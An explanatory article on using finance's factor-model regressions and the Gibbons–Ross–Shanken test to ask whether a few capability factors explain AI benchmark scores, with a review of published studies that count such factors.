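# Do a few capability factors explain AI benchmark scores? Testing the idea with Fama–French regressions and the Gibbons–Ross–Shanken test

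## The question, and how finance tests a factor model

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred mathematics problems or a collection of software bugs to fix, with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside evaluators run many AI models on the same benchmarks and compare the scores. Models that score well in mathematics tend to score well in coding and general knowledge too, so benchmarks with very different content rank the models in much the same order. A natural explanation is that a few underlying capabilities drive most of the scores. Financial economists make a similar claim, that a few common influences drive the returns on thousands of stocks, and they have a strict test for it.

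Nobody has settled why the scores move together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two possible explanations. Developers may work on every domain before each release, buying training data for mathematics and, separately, for coding, so that scores rise together without a shared underlying capability. Or there may be a general capability, something like IQ in people. The answer matters because people already track AI progress with single numbers. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Epoch AI placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Such a number loses little information if one capability drives the scores, but it can mislead if several do. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own domain.

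### The terms, on a small example

The numbers in this table are invented. The table shows four AI models' scores on three benchmarks, each marked out of 100, and the second column shows each model's "general capability".

| Model | General capability | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 22 | 24 | 48 |
| B | 2 | 38 | 43 | 62 |
| C | 3 | 58 | 52 | 72 |
| D | 4 | 82 | 71 | 78 |

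The three columns on the right are a *score matrix*: one row per AI model, one column per benchmark. All three benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and every pair of columns has a correlation above 0.96. General capability is the *factor*, a variable that many benchmarks share and that is meant to explain why they move together. To see how well it does, fit a straight line to each benchmark by least squares:

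score = intercept + loading × factor + residual

The line is 0 + 20 × factor for mathematics, 10 + 15 × factor for coding, and 40 + 10 × factor for knowledge. The *loading*, which finance calls beta, is the slope of the line and measures how strongly a benchmark responds to the factor. Mathematics responds twice as strongly as knowledge. The *residual* is a model's actual score minus the score the line predicts. Model D's predicted score in mathematics is 80 and its actual score is 82, so its residual is 2.

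The *intercept*, or alpha, is the part of a benchmark's average score that its loading doesn't account for. The four models average 65 on the knowledge benchmark. Their average capability is 2.5, which at a loading of 10 accounts for 25 of those points. The intercept is the remaining 40.

In finance a portfolio (a bundle of stocks) takes the place of a benchmark, and a month takes the place of an AI model.

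### From one factor to five

One-month US Treasury bills carry almost no risk. The *excess return* on a stock or portfolio is its return minus the return on those bills, so it measures what the investor got for taking a risk. The first theory of how large that reward should be on average was the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), which William Sharpe published in 1964 and John Lintner in 1965. *The Capital Asset Pricing Model* (Fama and French, 2004) dates the birth of asset pricing theory to the CAPM.

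The idea behind the CAPM is that investors can spread their money over many companies, and then the luck of each single company largely cancels out. Movement that all stocks share doesn't cancel, so only exposure to shared movement should earn a reward. The model has one factor, the excess return on the whole stock market:

average excess return on a portfolio = beta × average excess return on the market

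Under the CAPM, a portfolio with a beta of 1.5 should have an average excess return 1.5 times the market's. Jensen et al. (1972) defined alpha as the difference between an asset's actual average excess return and the one its beta predicts. If the CAPM is true, alpha is zero for every asset.

Beta alone does not explain average stock returns, at least in American data. Fama and French (1993), in *Common risk factors in the returns on stocks and bonds*, studied the 342 months from July 1963 to December 1991. Small companies mostly earned more than expected from their betas. So did "value" companies, those whose book value (the shareholders' stake according to the accounts) is high relative to their market price. Across 25 portfolios, average return had no positive relation to beta, with a slope of −0.22 and a standard error of 0.31.

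They responded by adding two factors, both built from stocks. Every June they split companies into small and big at the median size on the New York Stock Exchange, and independently into three groups by the ratio of book value to market value, with cut-offs at the 30th and 70th percentiles. Crossing the two splits gives six portfolios. The size factor, SMB ("small minus big"), is the average monthly return on the three small-company portfolios minus the average on the three big-company ones. The value factor, HML ("high minus low"), is the average return on the two portfolios with high book-to-market ratios minus the average on the two with low ratios.

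Crossing the two sorts is meant to keep the factors separate. The small and big sides of SMB have about the same book-to-market ratio, so the difference between their returns reflects little besides size, and the monthly correlation between SMB and HML was only −0.08. Fama and French acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary and said they had not searched over alternatives.

Each factor is the return on a portfolio that an investor can hold by buying one group of stocks and selling another short, so anyone can measure its reward directly by averaging those returns. Over those years the market factor averaged 0.43% a month, SMB 0.27% and HML 0.40%.

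To test their factor model, Fama and French sorted stocks more finely, into five groups by size and five by book-to-market ratio, which gives 25 portfolios. This sort produces a wide spread of average returns, from 0.32% to 1.05% a month above Treasury bills, and the model has to account for those differences. Some of its success might be built in, because the same two characteristics define both the factors and the portfolios. To address this, they also ran regressions with one set of stocks in the factors and a separate set in the portfolios.

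For portfolio *i* in month *t*, the three-factor regression is

Rᵢₜ − RFₜ = aᵢ + bᵢ(RMₜ − RFₜ) + sᵢSMBₜ + hᵢHMLₜ + eᵢₜ

Here R is the portfolio's return, RF is the Treasury bill return and RM is the market's return. The slopes b, s and h are the loadings, a is the intercept and e is the residual. Each portfolio has its own regression, over all the months. *Multifactor Explanations of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Fama and French, 1996) extends the data to December 1993, and two lines from it show how to read the output. Both portfolios hold the smallest companies. "Growth" means a low book-to-market ratio, the opposite of value.

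| Portfolio | Average excess return (% a month) | a | t-statistic of a | b | s | h | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, growth | 0.31 | −0.45 | −4.19 | 1.03 | 1.47 | −0.27 | 0.93 |
| Smallest, value | 1.08 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 1.23 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

In the growth line, the market loading of 1.03 means that when the market's monthly return is one percentage point higher, the portfolio's return tends to be 1.03 points higher, with the other two factors held fixed. The large loading on SMB fits a portfolio of tiny companies, and the negative loading on HML fits growth stocks. R² is the share of the portfolio's month-to-month variance that the three factors account for, here 93%.

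The model does not explain the portfolio's average return. The loadings imply 0.76% a month (the average return minus the intercept, or 0.31 + 0.45), but the portfolio earned 0.31%. The shortfall is more than five percentage points a year, and its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is −4.19. Anything beyond about 2 in either direction is hard to attribute to chance. For the value portfolio, the same calculation gives 1.06%, close to the actual 1.08%. The two R² values are nearly the same, so they don't show that the model fails badly on one portfolio and works on the other.

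In *A Five-Factor Asset Pricing Model*, Fama and French (2014) added two more factors. RMW is the return on companies with robust profitability minus the return on those with weak profitability, and CMA is the return on companies that invest conservatively minus the return on those that invest aggressively. The larger model did better, but it still left between 42% and 54% of the spread in average returns unexplained, measured by the average size of its intercepts. It did worst on portfolios of small stocks that behave like the stocks of companies that invest heavily despite low profits.

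### Two meanings of "explain"

The growth portfolio shows that a factor model can succeed in one sense and fail in another. The rest of the subject depends on distinguishing those senses.

In the first sense, factors explain the variation in returns. A successful model has a high R² and residuals that are uncorrelated across portfolios. If the residuals still move together, the model is missing a shared influence. This happens in the invented scores above, where the mathematics residuals for models A to D are 2, −2, −2 and 2, and the knowledge residuals are the exact opposite, −2, 2, 2 and −2. General capability alone already gives R² values of 0.97 and above, but a second factor that raises mathematics scores and lowers knowledge scores would explain both sets of residuals completely.

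In the second sense, factors explain the averages. Average both sides of the three-factor regression over all months, and the residuals drop out:

average excess return = a + b × (average market premium) + s × (average SMB) + h × (average HML)

When the intercept a is zero, the factors account for all of a portfolio's average return. Sentana (2008), in *The econometrics of mean-variance efficiency tests*, treats the intercept as the portfolio's average return after hedging away the risk it shares with the factors. If that average isn't zero, an investor can combine the portfolio with the factors to get a better trade-off between return and risk than the factors offer alone.

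The equation implies that a factor with an average of zero can't explain average returns, however much of their movement it explains. Two of Fama and French's factors had averages close to zero. TERM is the return on long-term government bonds minus the Treasury bill rate, and DEF is the return on long-term corporate bonds minus the return on long-term government bonds. All 25 stock portfolios responded clearly to both, but TERM averaged 0.06% a month and DEF 0.02%. Multiplying these averages by any reasonable loading gives almost nothing, so the intercepts stayed close to the raw average returns.

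A model can even track a portfolio's movements better while explaining its average return less well. With the market as the only factor, the smallest growth portfolio in the 1993 data had an R² of 0.67 and an intercept of −0.22% a month. Adding SMB and HML raised the R² to 0.94 but moved the intercept further from zero, to −0.34%. Later, in the five-factor data, Fama and French found that the other four factors fully account for HML's average return. Yet about half of HML's variance is independent of those factors, and portfolios still respond strongly to that half. Someone studying co-movement would therefore keep HML, even though it could be dropped if only intercepts mattered.

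Averages also depend more on the period. Tuck School of Business' *Description of Fama/French Factors* lists public monthly series from July 1926 to July 2026, about 1,200 observations. The documentation of FFdownload, a software package for working with these data, repeats the test on the 25 portfolios over the long sample. In that test, the three-factor model improves on the CAPM by less than it did in 1993, partly because the reward for holding value stocks has shrunk since the mid-2000s.

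The two senses are related, because when the factors absorb most of the movement, little noise remains and small intercepts become easy to detect. In the 1996 regressions, the average R² was 0.93 and the average intercept, ignoring sign, was only 0.093% a month, yet Fama and French could still reject the hypothesis that all 25 true intercepts were zero. They used the Gibbons–Ross–Shanken (GRS) test, a 1989 F-test that considers all the intercepts together and tests only the second sense.

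Most research on AI capability factors concerns the first. It starts from correlations between benchmarks, which are calculated after subtracting each benchmark's average, so the analysis has no information about the averages. In the invented scores, giving every model ten extra points on the knowledge benchmark changes only the intercept, which rises from 40 to 50. All the correlations, loadings, residuals and R² values stay the same.

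It is harder to tell whether an intercept of 40 is a failure of the factor for a benchmark than for a stock portfolio, because the intercept depends on where the capability scale starts. If general capability is numbered from 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 4, the mathematics intercept rises from 0 to 20 although no model has changed. Finance doesn't have this problem because its factors are returns, and a return of zero has a fixed meaning. It means that the market did no better than Treasury bills, or that small stocks did no better than big ones. A capability scale has no natural zero, so testing intercepts on benchmarks first requires a quantity that has one. Searches up to December 2026 found no published application of the GRS test to benchmark scores, so anyone who wants to run one has to assemble the procedure from its parts.

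## The Gibbons–Ross–Shanken test

Returns are noisy, so the estimated intercepts differ from zero even when every true intercept is zero. A test has to distinguish this noise from a flaw in the model. The obvious procedure is to look for large values among the t-statistics that regression software reports for each intercept.

### Why separate t-tests are not enough

Testing each intercept separately gives many chances for error. A t-test at the 5% level wrongly rejects a true zero one time in twenty. With 25 portfolios and independent residuals, the chance that at least one intercept looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, even if the model is perfect. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 25 intercepts then needs a p-value below 0.2%, or a t-statistic above about 3.1, to count as significant.

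That remedy keeps false alarms down, but it ignores the correlation between the errors in the intercepts, which arises because the residuals of different portfolios in the same month are correlated. Suppose two portfolios have residuals with a correlation of 0.9, and each intercept is 1.5 standard errors from zero, so neither is significant alone. If both intercepts are positive, the same lucky months probably raised both, and the pair is hardly better evidence than one of them. If one is positive and the other negative, luck is a poor explanation, because a lucky month for one portfolio is usually a lucky month for the other. In a long sample, the GRS statistic is 1.2 when the signs agree and 22.5 when they differ, and anything above 3.0 is significant at the 5% level.

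### The statistic

Gibbons, Ross and Shanken (1989), in *A Test of the Efficiency of a Given Portfolio*, combined all the intercepts into one number with an exact distribution, even in small samples:

F = ((T − N − K)/N) × (a′S⁻¹a)/(1 + m′V⁻¹m)

T is the number of observations (here months), N the number of test portfolios, meaning those whose averages the model has to explain, and K the number of factors. The other symbols come from the N regressions and the factors:

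- **a** is the column of N estimated intercepts.
- **S** is the covariance matrix of the residuals, with each portfolio's residual variance on the diagonal and the covariances between portfolios elsewhere.
- **m** is the column of K factor averages.
- **V** is the covariance matrix of the factors.

Both covariance matrices use T as the divisor. The prime turns a column vector into a row vector, and the superscript −1 marks a matrix inverse, so a′S⁻¹a and m′V⁻¹m are each a single number.

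With one portfolio, a′S⁻¹a is the squared intercept divided by the residual variance, so an intercept of 0.1% gives a larger value the more closely the factors track the portfolio. With several portfolios, S⁻¹ also accounts for correlations between the residuals, which is why the signs mattered so much in the invented case.

The term 1 + m′V⁻¹m corrects for the precision of the intercepts. An intercept is the fitted return when every factor is zero. If the factors average far from zero relative to their spread, few months lie near that point and the intercept is less certain. The correction is small for monthly stock returns. In the lecture slides *Multivariate Tests of the CAPM*, the market's average excess return from July 1926 to December 2014 is 0.121 times its standard deviation, so the term equals 1 + 0.121², or 1.015. The term would be larger for gains in benchmark scores if their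 average were large relative to their spread.

The multiplier (T − N − K)/N scales the statistic so that, if all the true intercepts are zero, it follows the F distribution with N and T − N − K degrees of freedom. The mean of this distribution is close to 1 in a long sample. The p-value is the probability, under the same assumption, of a value at least as large as the one observed. With 25 portfolios and several hundred months, the 5% cut-off is about 1.5.

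*Testing and Ranking of Asset Pricing Models Using the GRS Statistic* (2024) gives the first proof of this distribution for any number of factors. It has three steps:

1. With normal residuals, the estimated intercepts are jointly normal. When the true intercepts are zero, the estimates centre on zero, and their covariance matrix is the true residual covariance matrix times (1 + m′V⁻¹m)/T.
2. The estimated residual covariance matrix is independent of the estimated intercepts. It follows a Wishart distribution, the many-variable counterpart of the chi-square distribution that a sample variance follows.
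3. Dividing the squared normal part by the Wishart part gives a quantity called Hotelling's T-squared. A standard result turns it into an F distribution after multiplication by a constant, and (T − N − K)/N comes from that constant.

With one portfolio and one factor, the test should reduce to the familiar t-test. All four symbols are then ordinary numbers, and the statistic is

F = (T − 2) × (a²/S)/(1 + m²/V)

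Regression software divides by T − 2 when it estimates the residual variance, which gives S × T/(T − 2). The squared standard error of the intercept is that variance times (1 + m²/V)/T, or S(1 + m²/V)/(T − 2). Dividing a² by this gives F, so F is the square of the intercept's t-statistic.

The divisors are a common source of mistakes. Dividing by T − 1 instead of T when computing V makes the statistic slightly too high. A larger error comes from dividing by T when computing S but using the multiplier from a formula with a different divisor. *Testing and Ranking* found this error in an R package. It inflates the statistic by a factor of T/(T − K − 1), or 11% for 60 months and five factors.

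### The test as a comparison of Sharpe ratios

The Sharpe ratio of a portfolio is its average excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return. Moving half the money into Treasury bills halves both numbers and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the ratio measures the quality of an investment regardless of how much risk the investor wants.

A portfolio is *mean-variance efficient* if no combination of the available assets has a higher average return for the same variance. When investors can also hold Treasury bills, the efficient portfolios are those with the highest attainable Sharpe ratio. If the intercepts are all zero, some combination of the factors is efficient, and adding the test portfolios can't raise the Sharpe ratio any further.

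To see why, we can start with any set of assets with average excess returns μ and covariance matrix Ω. An investor who minimises variance for a given average return holds the assets in proportion to Ω⁻¹μ. This portfolio has a squared Sharpe ratio of μ′Ω⁻¹μ, the highest possible with those assets. For the factors alone, the highest squared Sharpe ratio is m′V⁻¹m, which already appears in the formula for F.

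The Sharpe ratio of the best mix of factors depends heavily on how the factors are correlated. In the data that Fama and French used for their five-factor model, the monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.11 for the market factor and 0.16 for the investment factor, CMA. Their correlation was −0.39, so each offset some of the other's risk. These figures imply that the best mix of the two has a Sharpe ratio of 0.25.

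An investor can hedge each test portfolio by selling short an amount of each factor equal to the portfolio's loading on it. The hedged portfolio's return is the intercept plus the residual. The hedged portfolios have average returns a and covariance matrix S, and least squares makes them uncorrelated with the factors over the sample. Hedging doesn't limit the investor's choices, because buying the factors back recovers the original portfolios.

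When two groups of assets are uncorrelated with each other, their highest squared Sharpe ratios add up. The highest squared Sharpe ratio from everything together is therefore m′V⁻¹m + a′S⁻¹a. Rearranging gives

a′S⁻¹a = (highest squared Sharpe ratio from factors and test portfolios) − (highest from factors alone)

On a graph with standard deviation on the horizontal axis and average excess return on the vertical axis, Treasury bills sit at the origin and every portfolio is a point. The slope of a straight line from the origin through a portfolio is that portfolio's Sharpe ratio. The test compares the steepest line available from the factors alone with the steepest line available from the factors and test portfolios together. If the model is true, the two lines coincide in the long run. The GRS statistic measures the gap between them in the sample.

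Adding assets always raises the best Sharpe ratio measured in a sample, even when they add nothing to the true one, because some mix of them looks good in hindsight. Sentana simulated two years of daily returns on a reference asset and three additional assets that, by construction, added nothing to the best Sharpe ratio. Anyone who ignored sampling error would have concluded every time that the additional assets were worth having.

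*Multivariate Tests of the CAPM* has an example with ten industry portfolios and the market as the only factor. The statistic is 2.86 and the p-value is 0.0016. These results imply that the line for the market alone has a slope of 0.12 and the line for the market and industries together has a slope of 0.21. If the market had been efficient, chance would typically have raised the slope to about 0.16. The slope of 0.21 is far enough above that for the test to reject the CAPM.

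### Assumptions and repairs

The F distribution is exact if, given the factors, the residuals are normal, are independent from one month to the next, and have the same covariance matrix every month. Residuals of different portfolios in the same month may be correlated, and the factors need not be normal.

T must also exceed N + K. With fewer observations, some combination of the test portfolios has no residual variance in the sample, so S has no inverse. *A Test of the Efficiency of a Given Portfolio in High Dimensions* (Chernov, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) uses random matrix theory to handle large numbers of portfolios.

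Finally, the factors must be excess returns, or differences between returns such as SMB, because the reward for exposure to such a factor equals the factor's own average, m. For a variable that nobody can buy, such as inflation, the reward may be some other number, λ. A portfolio with loading b then has an average excess return of bλ, but its regression accounts for bm. The intercept is therefore b(λ − m), which can be far from zero even if the model is true. One solution is to estimate λ by regressing the portfolios' returns on their loadings each month and averaging the slopes. Fama and MacBeth introduced this procedure in 1973, and FFdownload's documentation includes code for it.

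Stock returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution, and their volatility changes over time. Sentana's survey covers several ways to deal with these problems. The generalised method of moments estimates the uncertainty of the intercepts without assuming normal residuals or constant variance. Other tests replace the normal distribution with the broader elliptical family, which includes fat-tailed distributions. These tests can use the data more efficiently, but some give misleading answers if the assumed distribution is wrong.

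A bootstrap preserves the tails of the real data. Fama and French (1993) set all the intercepts to zero and built 10,000 artificial samples by drawing months at random from the real data. The p-value of the three-factor model rose only from 0.039 to 0.049, which suggests that fat tails had little effect on the test. But drawing months separately removes any dependence between one month and the next, so this bootstrap doesn't correct the test when the observations aren't independent.

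Tests that rely on large samples can mislead when the sample is small. *Testing and Ranking* compared the exact F-test with the chi-square version that many researchers use instead, across six factor models and 19 sets of portfolios. In 50.5% of comparisons with 60 months of data, the chi-square test rejected at the 5% level and the exact test did not. With 600 months, this happened in 0.8%. This is a good reason to prefer the F-test when there are few observations, even if its assumptions hold only roughly.

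The standard test also needs a riskless asset, since it uses returns in excess of Treasury bills. Zhou's *Small sample tests of portfolio efficiency* develops an exact alternative for the case without one. This test rejected the efficiency of a broad index of American stocks in most five-year periods between 1926 and 1986.

### What Fama and French found

The 1993 tests jointly covered 32 portfolios, 25 of stocks and seven of bonds, over 342 months. TERM and DEF are the two bond factors.

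| Factors in the model | GRS statistic | p-value, F distribution | p-value, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERM, DEF | 2.09 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Market | 1.91 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| SMB, HML | 1.75 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Market, SMB, HML | 1.56 | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| Market, SMB, HML, TERM, DEF | 1.66 | 0.025 | 0.029 |

The three-factor model did best, but the test still rejected it at the 5% level. The test statistic is a poor measure of how large the intercepts are. With SMB and HML alone, the stock portfolios had intercepts of around 0.5% a month. Adding the market factor brought 16 of the 25 intercepts to within 0.1% of zero, but the statistic fell only from 1.75 to 1.56 because the market factor also removed most of the noise.

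Adding the bond factors even raised the statistic. They fit bond returns so closely that intercepts of 0.09% and 0.11% a month on two government bond portfolios became significant. Fama and French still thought the model with all five factors best explained stock and bond returns together.

Fama and French tested their later five-factor model, which has RMW and CMA in place of the bond factors, on six sets of stock portfolios over 606 months, from July 1963 to December 2013:

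| Characteristics used to form the portfolios | N | GRS, three factors | GRS, five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, book-to-market | 25 | 3.62 | 2.84 |
| Size, profitability | 25 | 2.31 | 1.87 |
| Size, investment | 25 | 4.56 | 3.32 |
| Size, book-to-market, profitability | 32 | 2.50 | 2.02 |
| Size, book-to-market, investment | 32 | 2.72 | 1.73 |
| Size, profitability, investment | 32 | 4.38 | 2.92 |

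In every row, the five-factor model has the lower statistic and the test rejects both models. Fama and French did not print individual p-values, but they reported that for four of the six sets, the p-values of all their models round to 0.000. The models did best on the portfolios formed on size and profitability, where the p-values were still below 0.04.

The Sharpe ratios behind the first row show how much the three-factor model misses. The best mix of the three factors has a monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.21, calculated from the published factor statistics. Adding the 25 portfolios raises it to about 0.46, whereas luck alone would typically have raised it to 0.30. An investor couldn't have earned all of that difference, because the weights are chosen with hindsight and the calculation assumes free, unlimited short selling, including of very small companies.

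Much of the five-factor model's trouble explaining returns comes from those companies. The portfolio of the smallest growth stocks has an intercept of −0.29% a month with a t-statistic of −3.31, which is enough on its own to reject the hypothesis that all 25 portfolios have zero intercepts, even after a Bonferroni correction. The average absolute intercept across the 25 is only 0.094% a month, while the portfolios' average excess returns range from 0.26% to 1.15%.

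Fama and French regard any asset pricing model as a simplification that a powerful enough test will reject, so a model can stay in use after the test rejects it. A true gap between the two lines, however small, adds to the statistic in proportion to the number of observations, so a long enough sample will eventually lead to rejection. They were therefore more interested in which model comes closest. In a 2013 draft, they described the five-factor model as rejected by the GRS test but acceptable for applied purposes.

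Comparing models by their GRS statistics needs care because the degrees of freedom change with the number of factors. *Testing and Ranking* recommends comparing p-values instead. Adding factors can also raise the statistic. On the portfolios formed on size and profitability, it is 1.71 for a model with just the market, SMB and RMW, and 1.87 for the model with all five factors.

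## How many factors earlier studies found in benchmark scores

The GRS test takes the number of factors as given, so anyone applying it to benchmarks must first decide how many capability factors to include. Researchers have been counting these factors since 2023 and have found between one and eight. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in their data and in their rules for counting factors.

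### The methods

The table of invented scores for models A to D listed each model's general capability. In real data nobody observes capabilities directly, so researchers have to estimate the factors from the score matrix.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) replaces many benchmarks with a few weighted sums. It first subtracts each benchmark's average, which leaves a centred score zᵢⱼ for model *i* on benchmark *j*. The first principal component is the weighted sum

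cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w_N zᵢ_N

whose weights make it vary as much as possible across models, under the condition that the squared weights add up to one. The second component is the sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the invented scores, the first component has weights of 0.74 for mathematics, 0.56 for coding and 0.37 for knowledge. These are in almost the same proportions as the loadings of 20, 15 and 10, and the component captures 99% of the variance.

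*Factor analysis* uses the same equation as a factor regression but treats the factors as unknown:

xᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼ₁fᵢ₁ + … + λⱼ_K fᵢ_K + eᵢⱼ

Here x is the score, μ is the benchmark's average, the f's are the model's factor values, the λ's are the loadings and e is the residual. The residuals of different benchmarks must be uncorrelated, so the factors must explain all the correlation between benchmarks. If there is one factor and every benchmark has a variance of one, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. The factor's share of the variance is then the average squared loading.

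Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes PCA as a factor model with the residuals set to zero. Quirks of a single benchmark, such as an unusual answer format, therefore end up in the components. For the same reason, the shares of variance explained by PCA and factor analysis are hard to compare. If every pair of N benchmarks has correlation r, a single factor explains a share r of the variance, while the first principal component explains r + (1 − r)/N. With four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.6, the shares are 60% and 70%.

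Factor analysis also requires a choice between sets of factors that fit the same correlations equally well. For example, a "reasoning" factor and a "comprehension" factor can be replaced by their sum, which looks like a general capability, and their difference, which looks like a leaning towards one of the two. Statisticians call this choice rotation.

The *bifactor model* fixes the choice in advance:

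xᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼgᵢ + κⱼsᵢₖ + eᵢⱼ

The score on every test depends on the general factor g. The score on a test in group *k* can also depend, with loading κ, on a specific factor sₖ that affects only that group. The general and specific factors are uncorrelated with one another.

*Item response theory* works with single questions. In its three-parameter form, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

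P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b shifts the curve along the ability scale, the discrimination a sets how steeply it rises, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. The version for several capabilities replaces a(θ − b) with a weighted sum of abilities minus a difficulty.

All these methods need a rule for when to stop adding factors. In *parallel analysis*, a common rule, the researcher generates random data with the same numbers of models and benchmarks, and keeps only the components that explain more variance than the corresponding components in the random data.

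### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public test suite. The models ranged from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The correlation between tasks averaged 0.56. Using the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, they found three factors: comprehension, language modelling (mostly predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. Together they explained 82% of the variance.

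Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (correlation 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (correlation −0.50). This is some evidence that the factors are separate abilities.

But 29 models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the fit was poor. The comparative fit index was 0.70, when by convention it should be at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, also gave three factors, but it used the same models. The evidence for the reasoning factor is especially weak. The factor mostly separates two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT from the other models, and according to the published factor scores, those two account for 78% of the variance in reasoning across all 29.

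A much larger sample came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the model-sharing platform Hugging Face ran openly available models through a standard set of benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), took 3,862 of its models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. All the correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human intelligence.

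Ilić and Gignac expected the structure that psychologists find in people, with a general factor above four narrower ones. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then indicated one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor for all 12 tests and one specific factor for knowledge and reading. It fitted well once they allowed the residuals of three pairs of similar tests to correlate.

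The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity of their tests may have inflated the model figure. Nine of the 12 tests came from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to predict scores more than to discover abilities. They applied PCA to the scores of 77 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions, on eight benchmarks. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. The first component was an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected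 programming.

The first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each family of models. Ruan and colleagues also used the components of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how GPT-4 would perform on tasks in which a model acts as an agent, for instance by using software over many steps.

### Newer models and larger data sets

More recent studies include today's leading models and also find one dominant dimension, but they disagree about what other dimensions exist.

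Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a PCA of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and its main weights were all positive and similar in size. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise.

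The second component gave positive weight to benchmarks of computer use and office work, and negative weight to benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. This may reflect Anthropic's decision to concentrate on agents and coding. Because the component separates two developers, it could describe their priorities rather than an ability that varies among models in general.

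Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found a similar second dimension in different data. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. To count the factors, they hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the others using different numbers of factors. Two factors gave the smallest error. Their final method predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points out of 100.

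To check their results without filling in missing scores, they looked for groups of models that all had scores on the same benchmarks. In four such groups, one component explained 78% to 90% of the variance and two explained 91% to 98%. These percentages are high partly because the groups are small. One contains 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent directions, so the first two components would explain at least 40% of the variance whatever the scores were.

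All 133 benchmarks have loadings of the same sign on the first factor. The second factor has coding and long documents at one end, and competition mathematics and web search at the other. Four of the five models with the highest values on it are again Claude models, from the 3.5, 3.7 and 4 generations. However, several of the benchmarks at the mathematics end date from 2026, while those at the coding end are mostly older. Part of this factor may therefore reflect the age of the models and benchmarks.

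Two other studies used factor analysis on recent models and found very different numbers of factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Using parallel analysis, they found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors. They interpreted these as skills, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

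The eight factors often group tasks that appear to be about different subjects and separate tasks that appear similar. Tests of symbolic arithmetic and summarisation shared a factor, which Maimon and colleagues attribute to the exactness both require. The question-answering benchmarks GPQA and TriviaQA fell on different factors, because GPQA requires difficult scientific reasoning while TriviaQA mostly requires finding evidence in a text.

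### Comparing rival structures directly

Most of the studies so far derived their factors from the data. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) specified six possible factor structures beforehand and compared them. They used the answers that more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard gave to individual questions from six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover instruction following, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, professional knowledge, reasoning over long stories and a mixed set of hard tasks.

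The table gives three measures of success. RMSEA measures the gap between the correlations a structure implies and the observed ones, so lower is better. The other two measure how well a structure predicts held-out answers. AUC is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher predicted value than an incorrect one, and guessing would give 0.5. The last column is the average size of the prediction error.

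| Structure | RMSEA | AUC | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| One factor per benchmark, all driven by a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| One factor per benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

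The most flexible structure, in the last row, comes closest to the real correlations but predicts held-out answers much worse than most of the others, a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model because it does well on all three measures and is easier to interpret. Its predictions are barely better than those of six unrelated factors, so the evidence for a general factor comes mainly from the correlations between benchmarks, which unrelated factors can't reproduce.

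The specific factors also behaved differently from the general one. The general factor rose steeply and consistently with the number of parameters, while the factor specific to following instructions hardly changed with size but rose strongly in models trained on instructions.

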